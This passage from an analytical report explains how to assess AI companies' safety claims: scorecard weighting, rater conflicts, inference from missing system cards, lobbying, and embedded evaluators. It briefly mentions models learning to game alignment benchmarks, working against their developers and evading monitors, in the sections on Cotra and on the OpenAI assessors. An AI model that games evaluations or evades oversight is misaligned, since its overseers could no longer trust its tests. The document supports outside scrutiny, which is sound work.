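The table shows how the totals change if governance counts for nothing or for half the total, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. OpenAI scores 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% on the four dimensions. Dropping governance hardly changes its total but moves it into first place.

| Company | Governance 25% (published) | Governance 0% | Governance 50% |
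|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 29.3% (2nd) | 39.2% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 32.7% (1st) | 33.8% (2nd) |
| G42 | 24% (3rd) | 19.7% (5th) | 28.8% (3rd) |
| Meta | 21% (4th) | 23.3% (tied 3rd) | 19.2% (5th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (5th) | 23.3% (tied 3rd) | 17.7% (8th) |
| Microsoft | 18% (tied 6th) | 16.0% (tied 7th) | 20.5% (4th) |

Google DeepMind's rank can range from third to eighth with no change to its framework. Because the published scores are rounded, companies within about a point of each other could swap places. Anthropic leads OpenAI as long as governance gets more than about 19% of the weight.

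SaferAI chose its weights by judgment. There is a good argument for weighting governance heavily, since a promise means little if nobody inside the company can enforce it. But SaferAI has no data showing that companies with higher scores cause fewer accidents, and there may be too few accidents to produce such data. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks first depends on the weights, so the safer conclusion is that both are well ahead of the other ten companies, as they are in all three columns.

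Ranks in the transparency index are steadier. The index also reports percentages for 15 large topic areas. If each area counts equally, Anthropic's score rises from 46 to 52, but it stays fourth. Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, and the companies tied at the bottom are no longer tied. The other companies keep their ranks.

Readers can't rework the AI Safety Index in the same detail because its experts chose their own weights within each domain and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

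### Comparing one year with the next

A score can change because the test changed rather than the company. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. But the researchers had also changed most of the 100 indicators between those years. They added 55 new ones, kept only nine the same, and deliberately made several stricter.

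The share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own reports dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that writes its own report can reveal things outsiders would never find. In 2025, the seven companies that did so averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25.

Who wrote the report explains only part of that gap. Without three companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs), the first average falls to 36.5. Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Still, the researchers wrote Anthropic's report, with the company's feedback, and it scored 46, while Google wrote its own and scored 41. The real difference between the two companies may therefore be larger than five points.

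Some of the decline is real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Examples like these are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point drop, because they compare the same disclosure in both years.

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C in July 2026, but its score only moved from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and a panelist, and either change could account for a difference that small.

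Scores also need checking against the rest of the document they appear in. One passage in the transparency index gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the rest of the paper supports 46 and 31.

### Who the raters are

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the proposed ban.

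One panelist, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the SB 53 co-sponsor whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework. The institute says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest. Encode's role doesn't show that Revanur graded unfairly, but the indicators include companies' positions on AI laws, and outsiders can't check her grades because individual grades are confidential.

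The institute's funding gives less reason for suspicion. Its largest known gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but the panel has now graded his company xAI an F.

SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that it later ranked third of twelve. Expert advice may have made G42's framework better, but SaferAI also wrote the criteria used to rank it. A careful writer would mention the connection whenever citing G42's rank.

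The transparency researchers disclose their own ties in detail. One of them co-founded Together AI, an AI company, and another helped write the EU's Code of Practice. A third took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had settled the scores by then and that another member reviewed his contributions.

### What happens when a company doesn't answer

Raters treat missing evidence differently. SaferAI doesn't score companies without a framework, so Mistral, which promised one in Seoul but hadn't published it, is absent from the ranking instead of at the bottom. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in the transparency index and got no score. xAI didn't submit a report either, but the researchers considered it too important to leave out and gave it a score of 14.

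In the transparency index, a company that withholds a fact usually gets a zero, whatever its reason. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models, which may be a good reason but doesn't raise its score. A company can still get the point if it says that it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it. The researchers also sent every company its draft scores, and the replies raised scores by almost ten points on average.

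Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Answering is itself an indicator. Meta answered and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, which had answered the previous survey, didn't answer this one and fell from fourth to seventh. It is tempting to conclude that the survey decided both results, but the indicator is too small for that. It is one of ten in one of six domains, so if a panelist weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A would add:

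4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07 points

xAI's score fell by 0.52. Its silence may have cost it more than 0.07, because survey answers also provide evidence for other indicators, such as whistleblower protection.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation shows companies care. But the number of participants hasn't grown recently. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, also reported five participants.

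Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one that covers protection against removing safeguards, which a developer can't prevent once users have downloaded the weights. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey, and Meta has done both.

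In response to the complaint that SaferAI punishes companies for not writing things down, Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but argue that frameworks are meant to create that accountability. This argument is persuasive for promises about when a company will stop a release, but less so for security details, as with the White House commitments.

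### Questions to ask before citing a grade

1. *Did the raters score a promise, a document or an action?* "Anthropic's framework scored highest" is accurate. "Anthropic is the safest company" needs other evidence.
2. *Which version or model did they score?* IBM's 95 is for Granite 3.3, and IBM appears in neither of the two safety rankings.
3. *When did they stop collecting evidence?* The publication date may be weeks or months later.
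4. *What does a zero mean?* It can stand for a refusal, a missing document or something the raters failed to find.
5. *Would the rank survive other reasonable weights?* If not, cite the score for the relevant dimension and leave out the rank.
6. *Did the test change?* A trend needs the same indicators, and preferably the same method of collecting evidence.
7. *Does the rater have a stake in the result?* Look for campaigns, consulting work, investments and new jobs.
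8. *Is a second scorecard really a second opinion?* Check whether it borrowed its indicators or evidence from the first.
9. *Can the single item behind the claim be looked up?* SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so someone writing about Meta's threat scenarios can cite that entry and the framework itself, and doesn't need the 21%.

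## Which conclusions a mismatch supports

When a company's words don't match the record, critics often go straight to judging the company's honesty or the danger of its models. The table lists six conclusions, ordered roughly from those that usually need the least evidence to those that need the most.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The texts differ | Both texts, with their dates | Meta's edit to its framework under an unchanged version number |
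| The company did not meet a commitment | The version in force, proof that the trigger had occurred, and a missed deadline or contrary act | xAI's late release of Grok 2 |
| The company broke a law | A statute that covered the company, the model and the date, proof of every element, and no valid defense | The five points California would have to prove about GPT-5.3-Codex |
| The company misled the public | A statement, the way ordinary readers would understand it, and proof that this was false or seriously incomplete at the time | Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI speeds up its research |
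| The company was insincere | What its decision-makers believed when they spoke | Internal messages or sworn testimony |
| Its models are unsafe | Tests or incidents that show what the models do and whether safeguards hold | The attack on Hugging Face |

The order is approximate, and no conclusion implies another. A company can break a promise without breaking a law, mislead people by accident, or believe that a dangerous model is safe.

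### Where public documents stop being enough

Two saved versions of a document can prove that a company changed its text. A broken commitment takes more work to prove, but anyone can check a promise that has a deadline and a visible product, like xAI's promise to open Grok 3.

A breach of law is harder to establish, partly because the legal duty may apply to a different document. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as its framework under California's SB 53. A critic who finds a broken promise in the Preparedness Framework must now check that the governance framework contains or incorporates the same promise before alleging that OpenAI failed to follow its legal framework. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework could still matter under general deception law.

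Whether a company misled the public can depend on what it left out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger a mandatory outside review under Anthropic's policy.

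Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it gave readers more certainty than the company had. The evidence supports the conclusion that Anthropic left out important uncertainty, but not that it lied. Nobody could have reached either conclusion from the public report alone.

Evidence about sincerity is even scarcer. Zhu considers two explanations for why companies leave changes out of their changelogs. The first, drawn from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, is that nobody in a specialized organization knows everything it does, so the people who write the changelog record only the changes they know about. That would produce gaps, but no tendency to hide bad news. The second is that organizations display one set of rules and work by another, in which case unfavorable changes should be less visible than favorable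 ones.

Zhu found companies less open about weakened commitments, which fits a gap between what they say and what they do. But the difference almost disappears if partial announcements count as disclosure. An organization can also develop such a gap without anyone deciding to deceive. To show insincerity, a critic needs a record of what the decision-makers believed, and such records usually become public through lawsuits, leaks or whistleblowers.

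Evidence that is not public can favor the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, Zico Kolter testified at the trial of Musk v. Altman that the OpenAI board committee on safety and security, which he chairs, had used its power to delay model releases. It would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of public evidence that the committee had never intervened.

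A critic needs evidence about a model to judge it unsafe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July 15 models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". So a company can misjudge whether its models have crossed a threshold and still be right that the risk is low. A company can also meet a reporting deadline despite a lapse in its safeguards. Anthropic published its August Risk Report on time, and disclosed there that filters against biological weapons had been off for its contractors.

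Even good access may not be enough to assess the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to game it. If that is right, a company could follow its framework perfectly and still not know whether its models are safe.

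### What a missing system card shows

Suppose a company releases a model without a system card, and a checker wants to know how likely it is that the company skipped a safety test. The answer depends on three numbers, all invented here:

- Companies skip the test for 20% of releases.
- When they skip it, they publish no card 90% of the time.
- When they run it, they still publish no card 15% of the time.

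Out of 1,000 releases, 200 skip the test, and 180 of those have no card. Another 120 of the 800 tested releases have no card either. The chance that a release without a card skipped the test is therefore:

180 ÷ (180 + 120) = 60%

The missing card raises the probability that the company skipped the test from 20% to 60%. That is a good reason to ask the company whether it ran the test, but anyone who concludes that it didn't will be wrong in four cases out of ten. If the company publishes a card, the probability falls to about 3%, because companies skipped the test for only 20 of the 700 releases with cards.

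Changing one number at a time shows which of them drives the result.

| Invented scenario | Skip the test | No card if skipped | No card if tested | Chance that a release without a card skipped the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Skipping is rare | 5% | 90% | 15% | 24% |
| Skipping is common | 50% | 90% | 15% | 86% |
| Tested models often lack cards | 20% | 90% | 40% | 36% |
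| Tested models almost always have cards | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Companies that skip the test often publish a card anyway | 20% | 60% | 15% | 50% |

The result depends mostly on how common skipping is and how often companies test a model without publishing a card. The 90% figure matters less, because raising it to 100% would increase the result only to 63%.

The share of tested models without a card also falls after launch. Google and xAI have both published cards weeks late, so the share may be 40% on launch day and 5% two months later. If the other numbers stay the same, a missing card means a 36% chance of a skipped test on launch day and an 82% chance two months later. A checker should therefore report the search date with the result.

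A second missing card from the same company adds less evidence of a skipped test than it seems to. In the starting example, a missing card is six times as likely after a skipped test as after a completed one (90 ÷ 15), so it raises the odds of a skipped test from 1:4 to 6:4. A second would raise them to 36:4, or 90%, but only if the two cases were independent. They aren't independent if the company exempts models it doesn't consider frontier models from its card policy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because it will then leave out the card for every such model, tested or not.

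Nobody has measured the real figures, so a checker should not publish a percentage calculated this way. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to look up next, usually how often the company has published cards late or exempted whole classes of model. A skipped test isn't necessarily a broken promise, because some frameworks, including Google's, let a company test at intervals instead of before every release.

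### Six errors and a check for each

Counting published lapses penalizes companies for disclosing them. Suppose one company breaks four commitments and reports all four, while another breaks ten and reports two. A critic who counted only published lapses would rank the first company lower, even though it broke fewer commitments. A critic can avoid this by recording how each lapse became public and comparing companies only on things outsiders can observe for all of them, such as release dates. Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024, which it disclosed in its own review, don't belong in a ranking against companies that publish no such reviews.

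Selectively chosen cases can mislead even when each is reported accurately. A critic of OpenAI could write about GPT-4.1, which had no system card, and an admirer could write about o3, which had one. Even if a company keeps 95% of its promises, someone who checks 40 can expect to find two broken ones, which is enough for a damning article. The checker should choose the sample before looking at the results, for instance every model a company released in a year, and publish all the results, including the matches.

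A company is hypocritical if it professes one view while acting on another, but not if it has changed its mind. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked California to strengthen SB 53 in 2026, but it could have changed its position in those two years. Putting a company's statements and actions on one timeline shows whether the conflicting ones overlap. Google, for example, sent emails opposing California's browser privacy bill while staying silent about it in public. It concealed its position but didn't contradict itself, because it had not claimed to support the bill.

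One mistake is to attribute someone else's view to the company. The California Chamber of Commerce doesn't speak for Google, and Greg Brockman's donations aren't OpenAI's. A trade group's lobbying can be attributed to a company only if the company helped direct it. A founder's or executive's words or actions can be attributed to the company only if the person had the authority to commit it and was describing what it would do. A chief executive's promise on X about access to the company's own systems meets that standard, but Dario Amodei's gift to a super PAC doesn't.

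Comparing documents from different dates can lead to false conclusions. For example, someone who compared Anthropic's September endorsement of SB 53 with the bill's July text would wrongly conclude that the company had backed yearly audits. Writing both dates beside every comparison catches most of these mistakes.

A checker can test a motive inferred from spending by writing down the opposite motive and asking whether the same figure would fit it. Anthropic's record lobbying total, for example, would fit a campaign for tighter rules or for looser ones. When both motives fit, the checker needs a letter, a proposed amendment or testimony to tell which is right.

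### Opposing a bill while supporting safety

A company can support safety and still lobby against a particular safety bill, though critics often treat such lobbying as proof that it doesn't care about safety. The bill may cover the wrong models, require tests that don't work, or keep safety staff busy with paperwork. It may also come from the wrong legislature, as OpenAI argued about SB 1047. People with no money at stake can have the same objections.

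When a company says it wants safety rules but objects to a particular bill, the best test is to look at all of its positions together. It should be able to name a binding rule it would accept, including one that would burden it, and it should drop its opposition once lawmakers fix the problem it complained about. If it opposes every bill that might pass, each time for a new reason, and supports only rules that nobody is about to adopt, its support places no burden on it. A preference for federal law can work this way, because a company can hold it for years without having to comply with anything.

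This is a fair test, and OpenAI's record on it is mixed. OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws, which it probably wouldn't have done if it opposed all binding rules. But it supported them only after SB 53 was signed, when it faced similar duties in California anyway.

A company could also fail the test and still be sincere, if its leaders think regulation would do more harm than good. Its lobbying would then contradict a claim that it welcomes regulation, but not a claim that it cares about safety. A checker should therefore quote the company's claim before deciding whether the lobbying contradicts it.

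### What only inside access can settle

Some facts are known only inside a company, such as how widely OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo was seeking to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

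Until recently, outside testers worked under tight restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Testers also had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

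For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. The companies decided which non-public information the public report could include.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, then worked in Anthropic's offices from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

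Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access it gives METR's evaluators as "employee-like". The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it can require some redactions.

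In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

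METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they can't work through the argument themselves. Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR was left with some uncertainty, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

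OpenAI's program is newer and narrower. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, partly as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

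| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what the public will learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can require redactions but can't block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
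| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

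The restriction on internal models is the most serious because outsiders know least about internal use. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its complete findings. If Transluce finds a problem in an unreleased model, the committee will learn of it but the public won't. Transluce can, however, publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo Research's right to explain such limits an essential part of its agreement.

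According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, another of OpenAI's principles is that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before they publish. This makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a published finding may then describe a problem that no longer exists. A checker therefore needs to know when the problem was discovered as well as when the finding was published.

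Altman's promise is a good test of the ladder. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

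Mowshowitz separates Altman's promise from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged only to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pilots plausibly satisfy the accord but not the promise. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

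Even an assessor with access inside the company can't settle every question. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

For a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Of these, existing materials are the best evidence of what a company believed, provided that it wrote them before it knew a reviewer would ask. An embedded assessor can often establish whether a test took place and what the staff concluded from it, but establishing what executives intended is much harder.

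### A standard for publishing a finding

A published finding should let a reader repeat the comparison and let the company answer it.

1. *Quote.* Give the company's exact words, including any condition attached to them, and keep the interpretation separate. Zhu's project checked 2,130 quoted passages against the source files, but Zhu notes that this establishes only that the quotations are accurate.
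2. *Date.* Give the dates of the statement, the version in force, the act and the last search for evidence.
3. *Archive.* Save the files with their hashes, and capture pages that show an absence, such as a model page without a system card. These are the pages a company is most likely to change after a complaint.
4. *Seek a reply.* Send the company the quotation, the record and the exact conclusion, with a specific question and a reasonable deadline. "Which document contains the test result?" is more useful than a request for comment. Print the substance of the answer beside the criticism, or state that none came. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors let companies correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions, and the same rule suits a journalist or researcher.
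5. *Correct.* Change a wrong finding openly, with the date, the old wording and the reason, and tell anyone known to have relied on it. A finding can also become outdated without having been wrong. If xAI publishes Grok 3's weights next month, "not released" has to change, but the record should still show that the company missed its original date.
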